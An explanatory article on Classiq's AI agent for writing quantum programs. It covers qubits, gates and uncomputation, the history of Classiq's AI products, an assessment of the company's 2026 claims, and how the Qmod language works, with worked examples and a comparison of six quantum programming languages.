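# Classiq's Quantum AI Agent: turning plain-language requests into quantum programs

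## What a quantum program is and why it is hard to write

On 23 April 2026 Classiq, a quantum software company, announced an AI agent that turns a request in ordinary language into a program for a quantum computer. The user describes a goal, and the agent "plans, models, synthesizes, executes, and analyzes a quantum program", according to Classiq's *Getting started*. The agent's usefulness depends on how hard the same work is for a person. Quantum programs are hard to write mostly because of the physics of quantum computers.

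### Qubits, gates and the Bell state

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Two numbers, called amplitudes, describe this combination, one for 0 and one for 1. Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of getting the corresponding value when the qubit is measured. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two contributions to the same result can cancel, and quantum algorithms depend on this.

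A programmer cannot read amplitudes directly. Measuring a qubit gives a 0 or 1 and ends the superposition, so the programmer has to run the same program many times and count the results, as IBM's *Build and run your first quantum program* explains. IBM (2026) describes applications that need millions to billions of runs.

Several qubits share one set of amplitudes, with one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and fifty have about a quadrillion. An ordinary computer can simulate a small quantum program by tracking every amplitude, and most people test their code this way. For large programs, this is generally impractical because there are too many amplitudes to track.

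A gate is one elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. A circuit's width is its number of qubits, and its depth is the number of layers of gates that have to run one after another. Gates in the same layer can run at the same time because no two of them share a qubit. Depth roughly tracks running time, according to IBM's *Running quantum circuits*.

The usual first program uses two gates to prepare a "Bell state" on two qubits. Classiq works through the arithmetic in a tutorial. Both qubits start at 0. A Hadamard gate puts the first into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, with an amplitude of 1/√2, or about 0.707, for each. The pair's four amplitudes, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, are now 0.707, 0, 0.707, 0. A controlled-NOT gate then flips the second qubit if the first is 1. This moves the amplitude of 10 to 11, leaving 0.707, 0, 0, 0.707. Squaring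 the amplitudes gives a probability of one half each for 00 and 11, and zero for the other two.

The qubits are now entangled. Each gives a random result, but the two results always match. IBM's lesson treats the resulting histogram as a signature of entanglement, which slightly overstates the evidence, because tossing one coin and recording the result twice would produce the same counts. Distinguishing the two cases requires applying further gates to the qubits before measuring them.

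Classiq's documentation page *Quantum Engineer Plugin* shows the results of running this program 2,048 times on a simulator: 1,012 runs gave 00 and 1,036 gave 11. Each count is 12 away from an even split, which is unremarkable because 2,048 tosses of a fair coin typically miss by about 23. An ideal simulator never gives 01 or 10, but a real chip gives a few of these results because its gates and measurements are slightly imperfect.

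### Why larger programs are hard

The Bell circuit has a width of two and a depth of two, and is easy to write by hand. Writing by hand becomes difficult when a program has to calculate something.

Apart from measurement, quantum operations have to be reversible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the output. Some ordinary logic operations, such as AND, are not reversible. The AND of two bits is 0 for three different inputs, so an output of 0 could have come from any of them. The quantum substitute is the Toffoli gate, which keeps both inputs and flips a third qubit if both are 1. Because the gate doesn't overwrite its inputs, each intermediate value needs its own qubit. These extra qubits are called auxiliary qubits, or "ancillas" in the research literature.

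Quantum states also cannot be copied. A controlled-NOT copies a plain 0 or 1 onto a second qubit that starts at 0, but when applied to an equal superposition it produces the Bell state, in which the two qubits always agree. Two true copies would be independent and would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 a quarter of the time each. A programmer therefore cannot save a half-finished state to return to later, or print it to find a bug, since looking at it means measuring it.

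Auxiliary qubits add another difficulty, probably the least intuitive one. A quantum program can't simply discard a temporary value the way an ordinary program can. For example, if a qubit starts at 0 and goes through two Hadamard gates, it reads 0 every time, because the two contributions to the result 1 have opposite signs and cancel. Adding a controlled-NOT between the Hadamards records the qubit's value in a spare qubit. The two contributions to 1 then go with different values of the spare and no longer cancel, so the first qubit reads 0 and 1 equally often, even if the program never uses the spare again.

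Running the controlled-NOT again before the second Hadamard fixes this by returning the spare to 0. This is called uncomputation, which means running a calculation backwards to reset auxiliary qubits without disturbing the result. *Formulating Uncomputation Beyond Classical Ancilla Use* (Su and Yang, 2026) gives a small example, a circuit that flips a fourth qubit if the first three are all 1. One Toffoli gate writes the AND of the first two qubits into a spare. A second flips the fourth qubit if the spare and the third qubit are both 1. The first gate then runs again to reset the spare. Reversing the second gate as well would erase the answer, so the programmer has to know which steps prepared the spare and which used it.

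In a program with hundreds of temporary values, this takes a lot of careful tracking. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *MBUndo*, call uncomputation by hand "tedious and error-prone" and say it can account for up to half the resources needed to run a typical circuit. They cite a circuit that multiplies 12-bit numbers, in which an existing tool fits 144 temporary values onto 23 spare qubits by clearing and reusing each qubit several times. Clearing takes fewer resources if the program measures the spare qubit and applies a correction when the result is 1. Until recently, experts mostly worked this out circuit by circuit. Yang and Yuan automated it, and the simpler version of their method used an average of 36.5% fewer T gates than an earlier tool. T gates require especially large resources on error-corrected machines.

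Software can do much of the cleaning, but not yet all of it. Su and Yang tested automatic methods on 19 circuits. Earlier tools handled 12 and their own handled 17, though the gap partly reflects their choice to add harder cases to the existing benchmarks. One of their example circuits should shift the phase of one amplitude (roughly, its angle) by 45 degrees. Under the standard definition of uncomputation, the spare qubit returns to 0 as it should, but the phase shifts by 45 degrees in the wrong direction. Measuring the output immediately wouldn't reveal the error, because the right and wrong circuits would give the same counts.

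The chip also limits which qubits can interact directly. IBM's Nighthawk r2, released in September 2026, has 120 programmable qubits and 218 couplers between them, so only about 3% of the 7,140 possible pairs are connected, and most qubits have four neighbours. To run a gate between distant qubits, the compiler has to insert SWAP gates that move their states across the chip until they are adjacent. According to IBM's *Transpiler stages*, each SWAP requires three controlled-NOTs on hardware without a native SWAP gate. Two qubits with ten others between them would need ten SWAPs, or thirty controlled-NOTs, before the intended gate could run. Finding the smallest number of SWAPs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large circuits. Qiskit, IBM's widely used Python toolkit for quantum programming, searches for a good solution partly at random, so compiling the same circuit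 twice can give two different depths.

Toffoli gates also add to the gate count, since the hardware may need up to six controlled-NOTs for each one. The three Toffolis in Su and Yang's small example could therefore require eighteen controlled-NOTs, before any SWAPs are added.

All of this has to finish while the qubits still hold their state. On Nighthawk r2, a qubit keeps its energy for a median of about 200 microseconds, and errors build up with each gate. IBM reports accurate results on circuits of more than 7,500 gates. Those results are averages, which IBM estimated by deliberately adding noise and working back to what a less noisy machine would have given. Individual runs still contain errors. IBM's next chip, Nighthawk r3, has a design target of 10,000 operations on 520 qubits, which is an improvement but still leaves little room for inefficient circuits.

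A programmer can often use more qubits to save time, or take more time to use fewer qubits. Classiq's *Synthesis Tutorial* compiles one short program, which computes x² + 1 for every x from 0 to 7 at once, in two ways. The version that minimizes depth has a depth of 171 layers and uses 16 qubits. The version that minimizes width has a depth of 199 and uses 9 qubits, the fewest possible, because x takes three qubits and the result, which can be as large as 50, takes six. Which version is better depends on the chip and the rest of the program, and someone writing gates by hand would have to rewrite the calculation to switch between them.

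Vax, Emanuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Qmod* that difficulties like these make gates the wrong level for writing quantum programs, much as they were for ordinary computers before high-level languages became widespread. They work at Classiq and are describing its product, so their view is not neutral, but the physical constraints they start from are undisputed. Classiq has people, and now the agent, write in its high-level language, Qmod, and a separate program called a synthesis engine generates the gates.

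### Language models, agents and what they connect to

A language model is an AI system trained on text and code that generates text and code. It can write a quantum program the same way it writes an email, by producing a likely continuation of its input. On its own, it does not run the program. Its information about a software library also dates from its training, so it may be out of date if the library has since changed.

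An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a compiler or a simulator, reads the result and decides what to do next. The loop ends when the agent judges the task complete or reaches a limit.

A skill is a packaged set of instructions and examples that an agent loads when a task needs it. Classiq supplies skills for general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, with separate ones for writing, compiling and running a program and for interpreting the results. An agent therefore loads different instructions when asked to translate Qiskit code than when asked to explain a histogram.

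An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to tools or documents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Classiq's server lets an agent look up the company's current documentation instead of relying on the language model's training data.

People use "AI coding tool" to mean at least three things, and the differences matter when a company claims that its tool writes quantum software. One is code completion, which suggests code as a programmer types in an editor. For example, when the programmer types the Hadamard gate of a Bell circuit, the tool suggests the controlled-NOT, which the programmer can accept or reject. The programmer still designs the program.

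Code generation starts from a prompt and returns a whole program, which the user then has to run. Henderson, Henderson and colleagues tested this in *Programming Quantum Computers with Large Language Models* (2025) with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They asked in five separate chats for a program that puts two qubits into a maximally entangled state, such as the Bell state. If a program crashed, they pasted the last line of the error message back into the chat. All five programs for IBM's simulator were correct at the first attempt. The circuits for IBM's real hardware were also correct, but none of the programs ran to completion because they all used an obsolete command to connect to the machine. GPT-4 never identified the cause from the error message.

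An agent takes over the part that Henderson and colleagues did by hand. Classiq's one-sentence example prompt for the Bell state covers writing the program, compiling it, running it on the simulator and returning the measurement counts. If a step fails, the error message goes back to the language model, and the agent can revise the code and try again. With access to up-to-date documentation, the agent should be able to fix an obsolete command this way.

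Faults that produce no error message are harder to fix. Henderson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for an entangled state on a simulator from Xanadu, a company whose machines compute with light and need a different kind of circuit. In three of the five chats, the last program ran without crashing but was still wrong, even after the researchers had told GPT-4 that its code did not produce the state they wanted.

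## What Classiq announced in April 2026 and what it has released since

In a press release of 23 April, Classiq (2026) announced an "AI agentic layer", meaning agents that work on top of its existing software, with a "first-generation, expert-level quantum agent" behind it. Classiq presented the agent as a step beyond earlier code-writing tools. "AI in quantum computing has so far been limited to helping write code", Nir Minerbi, its chief executive and co-founder, said in the release. Classiq called the agent a "trained development partner" for work in pharmaceuticals, finance, aerospace, the car industry and quantum error correction.

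### The claims in the press release

Classiq said the programs the agent writes are "structured and maintainable", "fully validated and compilable", "optimized for real hardware constraints", and "hardware-agnostic and forward-compatible with evolving quantum systems". The last claim means the same program should work on different machines, including future ones. Classiq's reasoning is that the agent writes a Qmod description of what the program should compute, which Classiq calls a model, and leaves the circuit to the synthesis engine instead of generating code freely.

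These are mostly properties of the platform, and Classiq had claimed several of them before it announced the agent. In a February blog post about version 1.0, released in late January, Classiq (2026) described the software as "correct-by-construction", hardware-aware and hardware-agnostic. Someone who writes Qmod by hand gets the same checks and optimization. The agent adds translation from ordinary language to Qmod, and a mistake in that step can produce a valid model of the wrong problem.

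Classiq also wrote that the agent works across the "full lifecycle of quantum application development", and listed four stages:

- translating problems from a field such as finance into quantum models
- designing scalable algorithms
- optimizing circuits "under real-world constraints"
- iterating within a structured workflow

The list does not include running a program or interpreting its results. Elsewhere in the release, Classiq promised programs that "can be analyzed, optimized and executed", which leaves open whether the agent or the user executes them. Classiq's later products differ most on this point.

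Minerbi called Classiq's software "the only stack designed to be natively understood by large language models". Minerbi said AI can use it to develop applications that go beyond theory, because they compile fully and are "ready to run on real hardware". A program can compile and run but still give the wrong answer, as some of GPT-4's programs for the Xanadu simulator did. Minerbi also said that enterprises want to "build something that lasts" rather than "play with quantum".

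### Who certified the agents

The press release is titled "Classiq Certifies Expert-Level Quantum AI Agents for Real-World Applications", but the word "certifies" appears nowhere else in it. Read literally, the title means that Classiq itself did the certifying. The company named no outside body, standard, exam, benchmark or score, and it didn't explain which experts the agent had matched or on what tasks. It also didn't name any customer that had used the agent. At the end of the release, it listed Rolls Royce, BMW and other well-known companies, but only as customers of Classiq in general.

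Much of the press coverage reprinted the release, so it didn't fill the gap. Ur Rehman, in *Classiq Introduces AI Agent for Quantum Software Development*, added a three-point summary above Classiq's text and changed "certifies" to "introduces" in the headline.

In a blog post of 9 July, Classiq (2026) said that its own specialists write the benchmarks for its agents, run them continuously and review the results. It said its agent does better than general-purpose coding tools in these tests, especially on hard problems, but gave no figures in the post. In-house testing is normal for a software company and probably useful, but certification usually means that someone other than the maker does the checking, so "expert-level" was Classiq's own assessment.

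### Earlier AI tools and what was new in April

Classiq has used several names for its AI tools, and some of the tools overlap.

| Date | Product | Abilities | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Quantum AI | Turned requests and research papers into code; could also simulate the circuit | Demos and a contact form |
| August–September 2025 | AI agent in Classiq Studio | Helped users write quantum code | User's own language-model key |
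| 21 December 2025 | Built-in AI in Classiq Studio | Generated, optimized and ran models | No outside key |
| 23 April 2026 | Quantum Agent (announcement) | "Full lifecycle" | No terms given |
| 9 July 2026 | Quantum Engineer plugin | Modelling, synthesis, execution and analysis inside other companies' coding tools | Enterprise and early-adopter accounts at first; enterprise customers only by December |
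| 9 July 2026 | Classiq Assistant (beta) | Modelling and synthesis, but no execution | Active subscription |
| 6 September 2026 | Quantum Engineering interface (beta) | Modelling, synthesis, execution and analysis in one session | Active subscription |

Classiq Studio is a browser-based coding environment. Its first AI agent was Cline, an existing coding agent that works with language models from several companies. In its August 2025 documentation, Classiq told users to enter a key for their chosen language model, so they had to arrange and pay for the model separately. Classiq's *Changelog* (2026) lists the agent's installation in Studio under 8 September 2025.

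For people who preferred other coding agents, Classiq published a prompt to paste in at the start. It opens with "You are a quantum algorithms expert specializing in the Classiq python SDK" (an SDK is a package of programming tools). The rest tells the agent to use Classiq's high-level functions instead of gates, and lists the folders containing example algorithms and the Qmod reference. The examples and reference pages probably helped, and Classiq's later plugin also supplies instructions and reference material.

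Studio stopped requiring a separate key on 21 December 2025. Classiq said users could then "generate, optimize, and execute quantum models" in Studio with built-in AI. In February 2026, it repeated that Studio needed no keys and wrote that its AI was there to "guide engineering decisions, not replace them". A copy of the documentation from March still contains the old instruction to set a key, in the previous year's wording, most likely because nobody had updated the page.

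The other predecessor was Quantum AI, which Classiq advertised as "from Natural Language to Quantum Code". The product page had short demonstrations on insurance, shipping logistics and image processing for driver-assistance systems, followed by a contact form. Quantum AI accepted scanned research papers as well as plain-English prompts, according to an investor's notice, *Classiq INTRODUCED CLASSIQ QUANTUM AI, a natural-language-driven code generator for AI computing*.

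At least one outsider used Quantum AI. In *Natural Language Quantum Computing*, Siegelwax (2025) reported giving it prompts such as "simulate benzene C6H6 with QPE" (quantum phase estimation, an algorithm that can calculate a molecule's energy levels). From a single sentence, the tool designed a circuit and simulated it on an ordinary computer, and Siegelwax found that the results "check out given the necessary simplifications". The remark, in a November 2025 newsletter, is brief and gives no numbers, so it can't establish how well the tool worked in general. Still, Classiq's tool was already doing more than helping to write code, five months before Minerbi said that was all AI had done in quantum computing.

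It is therefore hard to identify a new product in the April announcement. Classiq's only recorded change for 23 April fixed a bug that had stopped most models saved with older versions from being synthesized. No agent appears in the other April entries. The next AI entry is from 17 May, when Classiq added GitHub Copilot, a general-purpose coding assistant, to Studio.

The April announcement was new mainly in what Classiq claimed its AI could do. In February Classiq had described AI as guidance for engineers, but by April it was describing an expert-level agent that could carry out complex work across the whole development process. Some customers may have had early access, since the July terms mention "early-adopter accounts", and Classiq could have improved the AI in Studio without recording it. In its July post, Classiq wrote that it had "introduced these agents in April" and presented the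 new releases as the step that put them where customers work.

### The plugin and the Assistant

The two products launched on 9 July differed greatly in what they could do. The Quantum Engineer plugin adds Classiq's instructions and tools to a coding agent the customer already uses. The agents Classiq listed at launch were Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Codex. With the plugin, the agent could write a Qmod model, synthesize it, run it, explain the results and work with the other files in the customer's project. Classiq recommended it for harder jobs, such as implementing an algorithm from a research paper.

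The Classiq Assistant was a chat box on the company's web platform and needed no installation. A user could describe a program or upload a picture of a circuit, and the Assistant would write the model and synthesize it. Classiq was open about where it stopped: "It doesn't run circuits, configure backends, or interpret results." (A backend is the simulator or quantum computer that runs the program.)

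One example prompt in Classiq's guide to the Assistant is to find all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 7 whose product is 6. The Assistant builds a circuit for Grover's search, a quantum algorithm that raises the probability of measuring a correct answer. Of the 64 possible pairs, four are correct: (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1). The Assistant could predict what the results should look like, but the user then had to click "Execute", choose a backend and read the answer from the measurement counts.

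According to Classiq, the plugin covered all four stages it listed in April, as well as execution and interpretation. The Assistant could translate a problem into a model and revise the model in conversation, but Classiq told users to set optimization targets and hardware limits themselves in another part of the platform. Optimizing a circuit under real constraints, one of the four stages, therefore remained largely the user's job.

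Classiq also warned that the Assistant could give incomplete or incorrect output for problems that need parameterized circuits or complex Hamiltonian simulation, techniques that matter for the industries in the press release. A parameterized circuit contains adjustable numbers that an ordinary computer tunes between runs, and many proposed methods for finance and chemistry depend on such circuits. Hamiltonian simulation calculates how a physical system, such as a molecule, changes over time. A drug company would probably need at least one of these techniques for most of its quantum work.

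The Assistant also handled only one request at a time. Synthesis sometimes failed at the first attempt, and the Assistant then retried automatically. Classiq advised against giving many technical details in the first prompt because this made failure more likely. That is awkward for experts who already know what the circuit should look like.

From the start, the Assistant required an active subscription, and the plugin was for enterprise and early-adopter accounts. On 9 August Classiq ended free access and made the whole platform invitation-only for new users, while existing users kept their access. In April it had written of "democratizing who can build" quantum software. The agent may well make quantum programming possible for more people within companies that subscribe, but the invitation requirement limits who else can try it.

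### The Quantum Engineering interface

On 6 September Classiq released much of what the April announcement had described and the Assistant lacked. It added an interface that it first called the "New Agentic Platform Interface" and now calls the Quantum Engineering interface. Like the Assistant, this is a chat page on the web platform, but its agent writes the model, synthesizes it, runs it and analyses the results in a single session. Users can start from an uploaded research paper, circuit diagram or existing code, and can inspect the result of each step. Classiq has since replaced the Assistant's guide with one for the new interface.

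Classiq added some important abilities later. According to its release notes (Classiq, 2026), from 27 September the agent asks customers who use their own account with a hardware company for their login details and runs the job there. From 25 October it could also read a circuit's exact depth and gate counts and use them to compare implementations. The interface had shown users such figures from the beginning, but the agent also needs them to choose between two versions of a circuit, such as the 171-layer and 199-layer versions of x² + 1.

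On 8 November Classiq added support for programs that alternate between a quantum circuit and an ordinary computer, which adjusts the circuit's parameters after each round. The agent can write the code that adjusts the parameters, but these custom loops run only on Classiq's simulator and with at most 24 qubits. A 24-qubit state has about 17 million amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can track, so none of these loops needs a quantum computer yet. For standard minimization problems the agent uses a built-in function instead of a custom loop. Since 22 November users have been able to paste in their own loops or ask the agent to cancel a job.

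The interface is still in beta, and some of its bugs have affected how it works. In September, Classiq fixed a bug that had prevented users from verifying the job behind a result the agent reported. On 15 November, it fixed the "Execute" button to act on the program the user had clicked when a conversation contained several.

As of December 2026, the Quantum Engineering interface requires an active subscription. According to Classiq's documentation, the plugin is available "exclusively to Classiq's enterprise customers" and supports Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Copilot. Customers on Cursor's enterprise plan also need an administrator to allow the plugin, because that plan by default blocks plugins loaded from a user's own computer.

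Classiq's advice to users is also more cautious than its press release. In its interface guide, Classiq tells them to treat the agent's output "as a draft to review" and warns that the agent may get a large or unfamiliar problem wrong or solve only part of it. Classiq doesn't guarantee correct results, so users should review the generated code and compare results with known cases where they can. Users who can't read Qmod can't review the code, so they can only check results for problems whose answers are already known.

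## The language the agent writes in: Qmod

The draft that Classiq tells users to review is a Qmod model. Qmod's "model-based" approach leaves the choice of gates to the compiler. To add two quantum numbers, for example, the programmer writes `z |= x + y`, with `|=` in place of `=` because a Python library can't redefine `=`. According to Vax and colleagues, a programmer using Qiskit would have to pick one of several adder circuits, set the size of each group of qubits that holds a number, and reset intermediate results by hand.

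The word "model" may mislead software engineers. In model-driven development, engineers describe a system in a standard notation, often diagrams, and generate code from the description. A Qmod model is text that looks much like an ordinary program. *M2QCode* (2025), which presents a model-driven code generator, objects that Qmod doesn't follow the established methods of model-driven development.

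Programmers can write Qmod in its own syntax or inside Python, and software can convert between the two. Running the Python version only produces a description of the program for Classiq's compiler, without running anything on a quantum computer.

### Variables, types and functions

A Qmod variable refers to one or more qubits, and its type determines how to read them. `QBit` is a single qubit. `QNum` is a number with three properties: how many qubits it uses, whether it can be negative, and how many of its binary digits come after the point. In an example from Classiq's *Quantum Types*, the four qubits 1101 mean 13 as an unsigned whole number, but −1.5 as a signed number with one fraction digit.

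Programmers rarely think about how many bits a number needs, because ordinary computers can use 64 bits for each one. On IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk r2, a single 64-bit number would take up more than half the qubits. Qmod therefore lets each number use only as many qubits as it needs.

Qmod can also group variables. A `QArray` is a numbered list, and a `QStruct` is a set of named fields, such as the quantities in an optimization problem. A general-purpose function can treat a struct as a plain row of qubits. For example, a function that puts every qubit into superposition works on any problem, whatever the fields represent.

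Assigning one quantum variable to another entangles the two, as a controlled-NOT does, instead of making an independent copy.

Functions can take quantum variables, ordinary numbers or other functions as inputs. Vax and colleagues define one called `flip_phase`, which takes a condition and reverses the sign of the amplitude of every state that satisfies it. They apply it to two qubits in an equal superposition, with a condition that is true only for 11. The amplitudes go from 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5. In a second example, they reuse the function with the condition that three numbers are in ascending order. Grover's search uses sign flips like these to mark correct answers.

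### Cleaning up with within-apply

To flip the sign, `flip_phase` first stores the answer to the condition in a spare qubit, which it must reset afterward. Qmod has a statement for this called within-apply. The program runs the "within" block, then the "apply" block, then the "within" block in reverse.

In mathematical notation, the pattern is U†VU, read from right to left. U is the within block, V is the apply block, and U† is U run backwards. In `flip_phase`, U writes the answer into the spare qubit, V applies a gate that reverses the sign if the spare is 1, and U† returns the spare to 0.

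Su and Yang's circuit of three Toffoli gates has the same structure, and its gates are U, V and U†, in that order. With within-apply, the programmer writes only the first two, and the compiler adds the third.

The statement also saves gates when the whole pattern should run only if another qubit is 1. Classiq's *Within-apply* explains that the compiler then makes only the apply block conditional. If V doesn't run, U and U† cancel, so they can run every time.

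This cleanup works only if U doesn't put the spare qubit into superposition and V doesn't change its value. In November 2025, Classiq (2025) added rules to enforce this, along with automatic uncomputation for a function's local variables, which often makes within-apply unnecessary. At first the compiler only warned about violations, but since 21 December 2025 it has rejected programs that contain them. The idea comes from Silq, an earlier academic language, as Classiq's *Uncomputation in Qmod* acknowledges.

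The rules depend on two labels, which Classiq's *Uncomputation* defines. An operation is a "permutation" if it turns each string of 0s and 1s into a single such string, possibly with a phase shift. An input is "const" if the operation leaves the probabilities of its values unchanged. The X gate, which swaps 0 and 1, is a permutation, but its input isn't const. The Z gate, which only reverses the sign of the 1 state, meets both definitions, and the Hadamard gate meets neither.

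For example, the compiler rejects a function that prepares a Bell state and returns only one of the two qubits. The other qubit is a local variable that has gone through a Hadamard gate, so the compiler can't safely reset it. Without the rule, the program would run and leave an entangled qubit behind, the kind of fault that made the two-Hadamard example give random results.

Some correct functions contain steps that break the rules. A Toffoli gate is a permutation overall, but the usual way of building it includes Hadamard gates, which are not permutations. Classiq says that automatically checking a function's overall effect isn't practical in general. Programmers can instead switch the checks off for a particular function. The compiler then relies on their labels for that function, so automatic cleanup is reliable only if those labels are correct.

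### How the compiler chooses the size of a number

Vax and colleagues illustrate size inference with the expression 0.25·a·b + 1.5. The variable a is unsigned and has two qubits, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The variable b also has two qubits, but it is signed and has one fraction digit, so it can be −1, −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The programmer doesn't specify a size for the result.

The compiler first works out the range of the result. The product a·b lies between −3 and 1.5, so a quarter of it lies between −0.75 and 0.375. Adding 1.5 gives 0.75 to 1.875. The result is never negative, so it needs no sign.

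The compiler then counts binary fraction digits. 0.25 has two, a has none and b has one. Multiplying numbers adds these counts, so the product has three, while 1.5 has only one. The result therefore moves in steps of 0.125. Four qubits, three of them for fraction digits, cover every step from 0 to 1.875, so the top of the range just fits.

In the example, a is 3 and b is in an equal superposition of its four values. Measuring the result gives 0.75, 1.125, 1.5 or 1.875, each a quarter of the time.

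Changing 0.25 to 0.3 would make this much harder, because 0.3 has no exact binary form. Storing it as precisely as an ordinary computer does would typically take 53 binary digits. Qmod therefore has an adjustable precision limit, and the compiler cuts off any digits beyond it and resets their qubits.

Inference also prevents programmers from declaring the wrong size for a variable, which is easy to do by hand. The compiler reports an error if the variable is new, according to Classiq's *Assignment*, but not if the program writes into a variable that already exists. In one of Classiq's examples, a program calculates 1.4·x and writes it into an existing four-qubit variable that can hold at most 3.75. Classiq describes the effect as rounding down, which fits x = 1, where the result is 1.25 instead of 1.4. For x = 3.5, however, the result is 0.75 instead of 4.9, because the variable has no qubit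 to represent the 4. If an agent wrote this code, the program would compile and run but give badly wrong answers for large x.

### Three ways to encode a result

Qmod can store the result of a calculation in the digits, phase or amplitude of a quantum state. In the formulas below, |x⟩ means qubits that hold the value x, and f is the function to compute.

In digital encoding, the result goes into fresh qubits as an ordinary binary number:

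|x⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩|f(x)⟩

This encoding suits programs that have to read the result or make a later step depend on it. The size inference examples above all use this encoding. It needs qubits for the result and often extra qubits for intermediate values.

In phase encoding, the result becomes an angle:

|x⟩ → e^(iθf(x))|x⟩

Each amplitude turns by an angle of θ times f(x) and keeps its size. Vax and colleagues use f(x) = x² and θ = π/4, or 45 degrees, with x in a superposition of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The angles are 0, 45, 180 and 405 degrees, and 405 is equivalent to 45 because a full turn is 360. Measuring x at this point would still give each value a quarter of the time. A later step has to convert the differences in angle into differences in probability.

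Phase encoding needs no extra qubits for the result and is useful for scoring candidate answers in an optimization problem. According to Classiq's *Phase*, the function must be a polynomial, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, whole-number powers and division by ordinary numbers.

In amplitude encoding, the result sets the amplitude of one extra qubit, called an indicator:

|x⟩|0⟩ → |x⟩(√(1 − f(x)²)|0⟩ + f(x)|1⟩)

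The value of f(x) has to be between −1 and 1. The probability of measuring 1 is f(x) squared. Vax and colleagues approximate the hyperbolic tangent of 0.8125 with a short polynomial, which comes to about 0.68, so the indicator should read 1 about 46% of the time. (They give the probability as close to 0.671, but that is the hyperbolic tangent itself, which corresponds to the amplitude.)

The uses they list are matrix inversion and Monte Carlo integration, which estimates averages. If x is in an equal superposition of many values, the probability of measuring 1 is the average of f(x)² over those values. A programmer who wants the average of some non-negative quantity can therefore encode its square root as f(x).

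Amplitude encoding has changed the most since the paper. In February 2025 a programmer could write a formula and have the compiler encode it directly. In November 2025 Classiq deprecated that feature, planning to remove it, and introduced two functions to replace it. One works from a table of values, and the other encodes the sine or cosine of a polynomial. Unless it checked the current documentation, a language model that had learned Qmod from the paper would write outdated code for amplitude encoding, much as GPT-4 did with IBM's connection command.

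### A knapsack problem

Vax and colleagues combine digital and phase encoding in a small knapsack problem. The knapsack can hold a weight of up to 12. Each item of type A weighs 2 and is worth 3, and each item of type B weighs 3 and is worth 5. There are up to seven items of type A and three of type B. The task is to choose the number of each, a and b, to maximize the total value.

With eight choices for a and four for b, there are 32 combinations, of which 18 are light enough. The best is a = 3 and b = 2, which weighs exactly 12 and is worth 19. Packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first would give three Bs and one A, worth only 18.

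The program uses the quantum approximate optimization algorithm, or QAOA. It starts with all 32 combinations in equal superposition, then alternates between a cost layer, which gives each combination a phase that depends on its value, and a mixer layer, which lets the amplitudes interfere. Each layer has an angle that an ordinary computer tunes to make good combinations more likely.

Most of the code is the same for any problem of this type. The parts specific to the knapsack closely follow the mathematics:

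| Part of the problem | Mathematics | Qmod |
|---|---|---|
| Number of A items | a from 0 to 7 | `a: QNum[3]` |
| Number of B items | b from 0 to 3 | `b: QNum[2]` |
| Weight limit | 2a + 3b ≤ 12 | `2*v.a + 3*v.b <= 12` |
| Value to maximize | 3a + 5b | `phase(-(3*v.a + 5*v.b), gamma)` |

Here `v` is a struct that holds both numbers, and `gamma` is the adjustable angle. The minus sign is there because the algorithm minimizes the cost.

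The cost layer is a single within-apply statement. The within block checks whether the items are within the weight limit and writes the result into a spare qubit. If the result is true, the apply block adds the phase. The program then resets the qubit. The best combination gets a phase of −19 times `gamma`. The full set of items is worth 36 but weighs 23, which is over the limit, so it gets no phase and has the same cost as an empty knapsack.

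Writing this by hand would take much more work. The weight can be as high as 23, so storing it takes five qubits. The programmer would have to build the multiplications, the addition and the comparison from gates, then undo them all. With Qmod, the programmer can also put the weight limit and the value into ordinary Python functions and use the same functions to score the measured results.

Code like this is easier to review because someone who knows the packing problem but no quantum physics could compare the last two rows of the table with the original request. They would still have to read carefully, because if the agent wrote `<` instead of `<=`, the program would compile and run, but the best combination it allowed would be worth 18.

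Some difficulties aren't visible in these lines. Phases repeat after a full turn, so when `gamma` is about 0.33, the best combination has the same phase as the empty knapsack. Larger values make the phase wrap around more often, which makes the angles harder to tune. On 30 November 2026, Classiq changed its ready-made tool for such optimization problems to scale the costs so that they span at most 1.

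The knapsack program is an example of how to write a problem in Qmod. Vax and colleagues don't report results from running it, so it doesn't show how well the algorithm solves such problems.

### A comparison of six languages

Researchers at CENFOTEC University in Costa Rica and the University of Illinois independently compared Qmod with five other languages in *Is Productivity in Quantum Programming Equivalent to Expressiveness?* (Corrales-Garro, Valerio-Ramírez and Núñez-Corrales, 2025). They counted the lines of code, excluding blank lines and comments, in programs for four standard algorithms. The last column below averages their counts for the first three algorithms.

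| Language | Deutsch–Jozsa | Bernstein–Vazirani | Simon | Grover | Average without Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qmod | 29 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 23.0 |
| Qrisp | 21 | 15 | 19 | 39 | 18.3 |
| Qiskit | 23 | 15 | 26 | 44 | 21.3 |
| Cirq | 24 | 17 | 26 | 44 | 22.3 |
| quAPL | 35 | 20 | 19 | 44 | 24.7 |
| Q# | 33 | 27 | 30 | 56 | 30.0 |

Qmod has the lowest average over the four algorithms, at 19.5 lines compared with 27 for Qiskit. Without Grover's search, which took 9 lines in Qmod and 44 in Qiskit, Qmod would rank fourth of the six. The Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, which tests whether a hidden function always gives the same output, took 29 lines in Qmod and 23 in Qiskit.

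Corrales-Garro and colleagues suggest that Qmod has abstractions made for Grover's search, and Classiq's documentation supports this. In one example, the programmer writes the condition that an answer must meet and passes it to a library function called `grover_search`, which supplies the rest of the algorithm. This helps anyone who needs Grover's search, but the advantage comes more from the library than from the language.

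The researchers also calculated "Halstead effort", which uses the number and variety of a program's symbols to estimate the mental work of writing it. Qmod's average was less than a third of Qiskit's. The very short Grover program also lowers this average.

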